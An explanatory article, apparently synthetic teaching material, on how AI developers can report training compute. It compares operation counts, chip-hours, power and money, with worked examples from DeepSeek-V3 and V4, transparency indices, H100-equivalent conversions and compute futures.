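# Reporting AI training compute: physical units or money

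## Operations, chip-hours, power and money: what a report can count

Training compute is the total computation used to train an AI model. It is one of the main inputs to a modern AI system, along with data and skilled staff. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and only a few companies can pay for it at the largest scale, so governments, investors and rival developers all have reasons to ask how much a given model took. They seldom get a full answer. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of openly available models and found only two that met their criterion for disclosing the compute used in the final training. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail about the method or the stage of training.

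A developer can report its training compute in physical units (operations, chips, hours or watts). It can instead make a value-based disclosure, which gives what the computing cost or what it is worth at stated prices.

### What training consumes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The chips compute a prediction, measure its error, and calculate how to change every parameter to reduce it. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

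The number of operations follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, derives it roughly like this. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass, which produces the corrections, takes about twice as many, so four. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

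operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters count toward the total number of operations. Some authors count a multiplication and its addition as one operation instead of two, which halves the total.

FLOP is an amount and FLOP per second is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

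A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Most papers use the term "GPU-hour" because most AI chips are graphics processing units. Chip-hours are easy to record, and cloud companies bill for them, but the number of operations in a chip-hour varies. Epoch AI points out that 20 GPU-days today include more operations than 20 GPU-days did ten years ago. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, rejects training time and hardware as a substitute for a FLOP count.

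Electric power, in watts, is the rate at which the chips and the building around them use energy. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads. Power multiplied by time gives energy. *Measured from the feed* (2026) converts the 665,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours that the video model Seaweed-7B needed into about 465 megawatt-hours, assuming every chip drew its full 700 watts throughout. Energy is only a loose guide to operations. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on image classifiers in which FLOP and energy use had little correlation across model designs but a significant correlation within a single design.

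Money is the least settled of the four, because a developer can mean several things by the cost of a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware and energy cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, counting only the value the chips lost during the run rather than their full price. It estimates that buying those chips cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. A developer could honestly report either figure as the cost of the hardware.

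### Two identities and an invented run

Two identities link these quantities. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI law, sets out the first, and Cottier and colleagues use the second to price training at cloud rents:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

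The peak rate is the most FLOP per second the chip can do, according to its data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak the workload achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Chips multiplied by hours appear in both lines, so chip-hours are the hinge between arithmetic and money. Dividing the second identity by the first gives the cost of a single operation:

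cost per operation = price per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak rate × utilisation)

A reader who has only a dollar figure therefore needs three more numbers to recover the operations.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, and pays $2 per chip-hour. The example is invented, but the values are ordinary. The peak is close to that of an H100. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% utilisation on H100s. Renting an H100 cost about $2 per hour at the start of 2026.

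Ninety days are 2,160 hours, so the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and costs $43.2 million. That is 7.8×10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which multiplied by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 0.4 utilization gives about 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, this would train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. With 700-watt chips, Epoch AI's power formula gives 13.8 megawatts for the site.

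The table changes one thing at a time and keeps the 10,000 chips and the 90 days.

| | Chip-hours | Operations (FLOP) | Power at full draw | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 21.6 million | 3.1×10²⁵ | 13.8 MW | $43.2 million |
| Newer chip (peak 2.25×10¹⁵, 1,000 watts) | 21.6 million | 7.0×10²⁵ | 19.7 MW | $43.2 million |
| Utilisation of 20% | 21.6 million | 1.6×10²⁵ | 13.8 MW | $43.2 million |
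| Rent of $3 an hour | 21.6 million | 3.1×10²⁵ | 13.8 MW | $64.8 million |

With the newer chip, which has the peak rate and rated power of Nvidia's B200, the operations more than double while the chip-hours stay the same. The cost also stays the same, but only because the example holds the rent at $2, while real rents differ by chip. The cloud company Nebius set prices of $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at peak and costs 1.9 times as much to rent, so a dollar figure would reflect most of the difference in speed, while a chip-hour figure would reflect none of it.

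Halving utilisation to 20% halves the operations and leaves the other columns unchanged, though the real power draw might drop somewhat. But a developer usually has a fixed amount of training to complete. To reach 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation, it would have to run for 180 days, and would then report 43.2 million chip-hours and $86.4 million. Measured in chip-hours or dollars, an inefficient run therefore looks larger than an efficient run with the same number of operations.

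When GPU rents rise, a training run costs more, but its operations, chip-hours and power use stay the same. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reports that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. In the same data, the rent for a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a different provider's figures, in which B200 rents rose 120% from January. The two sets of figures come from different dates, which may explain part of the gap, but using them to convert dollars into chip-hours would give very different results.

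The price also depends on who is paying. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a market note from a Chinese price-reporting firm, lists the same consumer-grade Nvidia chip at 1.92 yuan an hour on a rental platform and 1.2 yuan at a university. The firm attributes the difference to cost structures and subsidies and advises against comparing the two directly.

### Two real runs

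Actual reports are messier than the invented one, mostly because of utilisation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining, the long first phase on general text, used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.0×10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. The invented run achieved 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour on chips less than half as fast.

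Reflection AI's measurements explain why. Utilisation averaged 18% over the steps that ran, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went on crashes, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days in which the cluster was used for something else. With 6,144 chips, 21.9 days and 18% utilisation, the first identity gives 4.7×10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% more than the count from parameters and tokens. The 18% is correct, but it covers only the time when training was running, while the 21.9 days are the total elapsed time.

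Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report a much smaller job in three units. Their team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained an existing open model, using 87,842 chip-hours on B200s, 4.6×10²³ FLOP and less than $450,000 of chip time. They assume the same peak rate per chip as Reflection AI does, yet their figures imply 5.2×10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, five times Beam's rate. Some of that gap is probably an artefact of how they estimated utilisation. They did not measure it on the large model but carried over values of 35% to 85%, depending on the stage, from runs of a smaller one. According to Epoch AI's guide, which is older, anything above 75% is very unlikely even on a single chip. If the team had assumed a flat 30%, the same chip-hours would have given less than half the operations.

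A report in any of the four units has to state where training begins and ends, because the choice of unit doesn't determine this. The Thomson figure leaves out everything that another developer had already spent on the starting model. The $450,000 covers only the final training run, which directly produced the released model, and excludes experiments and failed attempts. Chen and colleagues put the whole development, including staff, at about $40 million. For Beam, a later phase of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used some 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the pretraining total. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run.

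### Comparability and hidden quality

Two reported figures are comparable if equal figures mean equal amounts of what the reader wants to know about. Units have a hidden quality difference if they are counted as equal but differ in what they can do. Quality adjustment is correcting a count or a price for such differences.

Chip-hours have the most obvious problem, which is that chips differ. *OpenMHC* (2026), a paper on models for data from wearable devices, warns in a note to its table of running times that the hardware differs from row to row and the timings are not directly comparable. Analysts can restate a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity on some chosen measure.

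Counting operations corrects for differences between chips, but not for differences in number format or algorithms. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and both Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally regardless of format. Improvements in algorithms make a larger difference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. If that holds, a model trained with 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP now would be considerably better than one trained with the same number of operations three years ago.

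Measuring compute in money adjusts for chip quality, since buyers pay more for a better chip. But they also pay more for the same chip when chips are scarce. When two developers own different mixes of hardware, the comparison also depends on whose prices are used as weights. Economists call this the index number problem.

### Four purposes

How much this matters depends on what a report is for. One purpose is to trigger legal duties, which a law can attach to every model above a threshold of compute, cost or revenue. For this, a regulator wants a number that exists before the model is released and is hard to dispute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour operations because developers can estimate them in advance, outsiders can check them, and they roughly track cost. The study also acknowledges that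 the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from computation they do while answering.

Investors and competitors more often want to compare rivals, to see who spent more or who achieved more with less. They need figures on a common basis, which someone usually has to construct. *Puro-2B* (2026) compares the costs of small language models, and for one entry it uses the standard rent of an A100 chip because public rents for the related A800 are rare. That entry shows what the training would have cost at another chip's price.

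Trends are easier to estimate than totals, because an error that stays at a constant factor cancels out. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice their estimates for owned hardware, but the growth rates were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.4 times a year. The growth rate still depends on the unit. Over a broadly similar period, the operations used to train notable models grew by 4 to 5 times a year, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Much of the difference comes from computing getting cheaper, which dollar figures alone would not show.

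The last purpose is to check a developer's promise, such as to stay below some amount of training or to reserve a share of its chips for a particular use. Others then need evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating the operations from both the hardware and the parameters and comparing the results. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the two calculations can be a coarse check, since there was a 40% gap in the Beam figures even though the developer published unusually full records.

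Should developers report training compute in a physical unit or in money, and is the answer the same for all four purposes? A physical unit may treat unlike things as alike, while money reflects quality but also scarcity, contract terms and bookkeeping.

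## DeepSeek-V3: one training run reported three ways

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model that performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the amount of training in chip-hours and in dollars. Readers can work out the third unit, operations, from the parameter and token counts it also gives.

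DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a downgraded H100 that Nvidia built for China after the United States restricted exports of the original in October 2022. According to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, the H800 differs from the H100 in its lower bandwidth between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
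|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek assumed that an H800 would rent for $2 an hour. The dollar column is the chip-hour column multiplied by two, so it does not show what DeepSeek actually paid.

### Operations and the number format

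V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the result eighteen times too large. Even the correct calculation probably gives a slightly low figure, because the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, an extra module that helps in training and DeepSeek can discard afterwards, and the repeat computation of some results to save memory.

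The 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pretraining, so the matching chip-hours are the 2.664 million in the table's first row. Dividing the pretraining FLOP by these chip-hours gives 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, or about 3.4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Utilisation compares this with the chip's peak rate, which for the H800 is about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, and twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. V3's utilisation was 35% against the 16-bit peak and 17% against the 8-bit peak.

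DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept the more sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculations and the output layer, in higher precision. Neither percentage is quite right, because the right peak lies between the 8-bit and higher-precision peaks and depends on the share of operations run in each format.

The choice between the 16-bit and 8-bit peak matters most to someone estimating operations from chip-hours alone. If they assume 40% utilisation, the pretraining hours give 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 7.6×10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak. The first estimate is close to the count from parameters and tokens, while the second is more than double that count.

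Counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one seems fair for this run, because DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens in each format and the training error differed by less than 0.25%. The switch to 8 bits left the operation count unchanged but reduced the chip-hours, and therefore the dollar cost.

Chip-hours also don't show the H800's slower connections. Moving data between chips would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once. A developer without that software would have needed more H800-hours for the same training.

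*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. Llama took eleven times as many chip-hours. At roughly the 40% utilisation that Meta achieved, its hours come to about 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP, or thirteen times V3's total. The two ratios are close, which helps to show that V3 cost less because it needed fewer operations. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses. DeepSeek achieved slightly fewer operations per chip-hour than Meta.

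### What the dollar figure left out

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data, such as the comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit training. The figure also leaves out staff costs and uses an assumed rent instead of the cost of buying the cluster. But DeepSeek called it the "total training costs" in the sentence before the caveat, and the abstractref​ers to the chip-hours needed for "full training", so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the cost of the whole project.

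The $5.576 million also leaves out the training of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which works through problems in long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek used that model's outputs as part of V3's post-training data, a technique called distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, cite V3 as an example of the "distillation loophole", their term for making a model look cheap by leaving its teacher model out of the accounts. They argue that this made the V3 project look far less costly than it was.

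DeepSeek's later figures suggest that the teacher accounts for little of the missing cost. The company first published a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, in material accompanying the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the hours. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour matches the published cost. Including that cost would raise the V3 figure by only 5%.

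The $294,000 is low partly because R1 started from the V3 base model, so most of the spending had already happened in V3's pretraining. The figure also leaves out experiments, such as preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. And the R1-series model distilled into V3 may not have cost the same as the one DeepSeek released. Still, the loophole that Casper and colleagues describe would matter far more for a developer that distils from a model much larger than the one it is training.

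Many readers took these numbers for the cost of building a model from scratch. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's $5.6 million at one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In January 2025 investors sold technology shares over DeepSeek's apparently low costs, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000, which covers only the last stage of one model's training, with the entire cost of building a future model, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected could reach $100 billion.

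Other reporters were more careful. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said R1's cost came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported outside estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the V3 project.

### Rent, depreciation, purchase and staff

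The range is this wide because people mean different things by the cost of a model. Cottier and colleagues set out three methods of calculating it. The simplest is the rental calculation that DeepSeek used. Their preferred method counts the value that the developer's own hardware lost during the training run, plus electricity. Their fullest method counts hardware and electricity for all the experiments behind a model and adds research staff pay.

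The second method rests on an estimate of how fast chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip depreciates as newer ones offer more computation per dollar, which gives this approximation:

value lost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, so under the formula, a full year of training on a chip costs about a third of the chip's value. That value includes a share of the server and the network.

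DeepSeek has not published what it paid for its cluster. Suppose it paid $40,000 per chip, including server and network. V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 318 chip-years, so the hardware would have lost about $4.1 million in value. In Cottier and colleagues' sample, electricity averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and electricity, which would bring V3's total to about $4.5 million. If the chips were already a year old when training began, the hardware cost would fall to about $3 million.

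To cover all of a project's computing, Cottier and colleagues multiply the cost of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4. In the four models they studied in detail, pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the full cost. Applying both ranges to V3 gives a project cost between $8 million and $35 million.

| Method | Estimate for V3 |
|---|---|
| Rent at $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
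| Hardware value lost in the run, plus electricity | $4.5 million |
| Purchase of 2,048 chips with servers and network | $82 million |
| All development, including experiments and staff | $8–35 million |

Every row except the first depends on the invented $40,000. The last row is especially rough because it applies ratios from American companies, which pay American salaries, to a Chinese company. An outside estimate of several hundred million dollars would probably have to include buying more hardware than this one cluster.

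Comparing the cost of two models requires using the same method for both. Cottier and colleagues' $40 million estimate for GPT-4 uses the depreciation method and is about nine times the equivalent estimate for V3. Dividing the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware by V3's $5.576 million gives a factor of more than 140. Both calculations use defensible numbers, but the second compares a purchase price with a rental cost. Cottier and colleagues recommend the depreciation method for individual models wherever the data allow it. They consider purchase cost more useful for judging how much capital a newcomer would need.

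### Final runs and the rest of OpenAI's computing

The cost of the final training run can leave out much of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's spending on rented computing was divided in 2024, when the company owned few chips. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. The documents also showed $1 billion for research, an expense OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the amount to $2 billion. Because it is unclear how OpenAI separated training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

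Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $0.4 billion. With every input at its high end, the run would cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI started from ranges for the number of operations used in training. Even the high estimates would add only a few hundred million dollars at $2 per GPU-hour.

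Most of OpenAI's research and development computing therefore did not go to the final runs of released models, which took about a tenth of it at the middle of the ranges. The total is uncertain because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last months of the year. But even if research had cost only the $1 billion in the documents, final runs would still have been less than half of it.

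A tenth is well below the share implied by Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4. But they looked at the development of single models, using evidence mostly about older ones such as GPT-3, while OpenAI's bill also includes work on models that it released later or never released. An investor who wants to know what it costs to stay at the frontier needs the company-wide figure, which even a precise estimate for a final run doesn't provide.

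### How often developers disclose

Few developers publish even as much as DeepSeek did for V3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers searched public documents for information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

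The average score on the nine indicators that concern compute was 26%. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, met all nine. None of the other companies disclosed the compute of the final run, the compute of the whole project, or the cost of building the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the nine.

DeepSeek came third with 44%. It got credit for R1's training time, hardware and compute provider, and for how it allocated compute internally, but not for the amount of compute. The researchers collected their material in May and June 2025, before DeepSeek published R1's chip-hours.

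Companies can also become less open over time. AI21 Labs reported 6×10²³ FLOP for its model in the 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about the models that probably used the most compute. Disclosure across the industry may be worse than the scores indicate, because another ten companies they approached declined to take part or did not reply.

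The two companies that gave costs appear to have spent very different shares on the final training run, so a final-run figure cannot stand in for the cost of a whole project. IBM put its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $2 million for the final pretraining run, $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer reported $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret this as about 80% for the final run, compared with 20% at IBM. Multiplying the final-run cost by five, which gives IBM's total, would therefore greatly overstate Writer's.

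In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked only for any sign of which company's chips had trained the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of May 2026. Their software searched each model's description page, along with its code repository and research paper where these existed. When the evidence was weak, a language model made the judgement. Even so, they found no sign for more than 40% of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

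Even these results may overstate disclosure. The software treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence, but a developer might mention CUDA only because the finished model runs on Nvidia chips. On the other hand, the search could miss disclosures made elsewhere, such as announcements in Chinese. A model can also pass this test if its developer discloses only the make of the chips, but to calculate chip-hours, a reader would need to know how many chips were used and how long they ran.

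### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

R1 and the later V3.1 and V3.2 models all used the V3 design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The first new architecture after V3 was V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. The V3 report included a cost table in its introduction, but the introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has none, and its chapters on infrastructure and pretraining contain no chip count, chip-hours or price. The separate model card from DeepSeek (2026) describes the architecture, licence and data sources, but not training compute, energy or cost.

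The number of operations is still easy to estimate, because DeepSeek still publishes parameter and token counts. The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, three times as many as V3. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

Converting V4-Pro's operation count to money takes a good deal of guesswork. At V3's rate of operations per chip-hour, V4-Pro would have needed 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. But chip rents have risen since 2024, and DeepSeek may have used different hardware for V4-Pro. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the company has not confirmed this in its documentation.

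DeepSeek adjusts for number formats when it compares how much computation its models need to produce a token. *DeepSeek-V4* states those figures in "equivalent" 8-bit operations instead of counting every operation equally. DeepSeek gives no similar total for training.

The estimate for V4-Pro also covers only pretraining. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. These teachers were trained as part of V4's own development, whereas V3's teacher came from a separate series of models. The estimate, six times parameters times pretraining tokens, leaves out the computation used to train the specialists.

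## Standard units for unlike chips

If DeepSeek did train V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, a total of chip-hours would combine hours in which the chips did very different amounts of work. A meaningful total requires choosing a conversion ratio, the weight that converts one type of chip into units of another. The ratio can come from comparing the peak rates on the chips' datasheets, timing the same work on both chips, or comparing what buyers pay for them.

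Comparing chips by peak speed and by price can give very different answers. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100, for China under US export rules. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak on 16-bit numbers as 148 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so by datasheet peak an H20 is 15% of an H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates chip sales, puts the average price in 2024 at about $12,000 for an H20 and $28,000 for an H100, so by price an H20 is 43% of an H100. Part of the gap is due to memory, which the peak rate leaves out. The H20 has 20% more memory than the H100 and reads it 19% faster. Part of it is probably that Chinese companies could not legally buy anything better.

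### Epoch AI's H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips sold by the main designers, uses datasheet peaks:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ H100's dense 8-bit peak)

The word "dense" matters because chip makers often advertise a higher "sparse" rate, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The University of Tübingen ML Cloud's specification page, *H100*, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without. Epoch AI's formula uses the lower number. Dividing another chip's dense rate by the H100's sparse rate would make that chip look half as fast as it is.

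Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that major labs now use them widely, both to train models and to run them. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Dividing by another chip's peak 8-bit speed would change every total by the same factor, so the choice of reference chip doesn't affect comparisons.

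An alternative is to multiply the operations per second by the number of bits in each number, a measure called total processing performance, which US export rules also use. For the H100 this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits. The two scores are nearly equal because halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the rate. For the same reason, the choice of format seldom changes the ratio between two chips. The ratio would change if only one of the chips tripled its rate in going from 8 to 4 bits, because its 4-bit score would then be 50% higher than its 8-bit score.

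Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from the datasheet. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 have the same peak performance as the H100, so each counts as a full H100 despite its slower connections. An H200 also counts as one H100, despite having 76% more memory. The unit measures capacity rather than use. The database includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and converting H100-equivalents into training operations also requires hours and utilisation.

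### Units for trade and statistics

An exchange needs a unit that both buyers and sellers accept. In May 2026, the US exchange operator CME Group and the price-data firm Silicon Data announced compute futures, contracts whose payout depends on the later rental price of AI chips. According to Li and colleagues, the plan used a "standardized compute unit" equal to one H100 doing 16-bit work for one hour, with preset ratios for other chips.

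The final contracts avoid the ratios, so nobody has to agree on how many H100s a B200 is worth. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) lists separate contracts for the H100 and the B200, each for 730 GPU-hours, the number of hours in an average month. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, both follow indexes of on-demand rents at specialised cloud companies, excluding giants such as Amazon. At $3 an hour, an H100 contract would cover $2,190 of rent. A company that rents both chips would need both contracts.

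Even chips of the same model may not be uniform enough to trade. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that clusters of identical chips deliver different output, which is why Silicon Data measures performance as well as price. In August, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, gave its preliminary view in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute may not be fungible like ordinary commodities, whose units can replace one another. It asked what adjustments for quality or grade traders would need, and how to stop suppliers from manipulating an index when they negotiate most prices privately.

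The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). CME had planned to start trading compute futures on October 5. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report from UDN that cites the Financial Times, says the regulator extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading will not begin before early 2027. *Shanghai to Launch New Electricity, Computing Power Futures* (Qi, 2026) reports that Shanghai is preparing its own computing-power futures.

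The Beijing company DataCanvas already charges customers by the "degree of compute", a name that echoes the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. According to Li and colleagues, one degree is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one hour, or 1.1×10¹⁸ operations. That rate is the peak of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, so an H100-hour is 3.2 degrees by datasheet figures. DataCanvas sets the ratios between chips by benchmarking them on particular kinds of work, and it separately counts the tokens that customers generate.

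Chinese government statistics have another purpose, to add up all the computing capacity in a region. Operators report their hardware's capacity every quarter, converted to peak operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and data-traffic meters. The telecoms industry standard YD/T 6693-2026, which took effect in June 2026, lists indicators for mixed hardware but does not set a reference chip. The national standard GB/T 47514-2026, which took effect that November, covers how to measure capacity from specifications and on running machines, and how to put unlike hardware on one scale.

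The number format can matter more in these statistics than any difference between chips. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization set a target of 1,000 petaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) at 16-bit precision for the end of 2023. About 1,000 H100s would meet it. A reader who mistook the target for a 32-bit figure would think it required about 15,000, because the H100's ordinary 32-bit peak is only 67 trillion operations per second.

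Some buyers and officials are starting to measure computing power by its output. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026), the industry increasingly assesses computing power by tokens because developers price access to their models that way. But the computation per token depends on the model. At two operations per active parameter, a token from DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes nearly four times as much arithmetic as one from V4-Flash.

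Li and colleagues count at least five different units called "standard compute unit" or something close to it. One of them, which Kohlenberg proposed in May 2026 for a clearing house, is flawed because it adds raw figures in different units. Its formula adds 0.5 times a chip's arithmetic rate, 0.1 times the processor's rate, 0.2 times its memory size and 0.2 times its memory speed, then scales the result so that an H100 equals one. Memory speed is in gigabytes per second, so the H100's figure is 3,350, which supplies more than half the total despite a weight of only 0.2. The formula makes an H200 with the same host processor worth 1.25 H100s, but it would be worth 1.02 if memory speed were in terabytes per second.

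### Datasheet weights against measured weights

Li and colleagues avoid that mistake by dividing each figure by the H100's before adding. They work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that runs D-PIN, a computing network built from several makes of chip, and they designed a unit for metering it. Their datasheet version is:

weight = 0.35 × arithmetic + 0.20 × memory size + 0.25 × memory speed + 0.15 × connection speed + 0.05 × energy efficiency

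KunlunMeta also has a measured weight for most of its chips, based on its own benchmarks and customers' workloads. Li and colleagues published both weights side by side in October 2026. The table adds the ratio of 16-bit peaks from the same datasheets.

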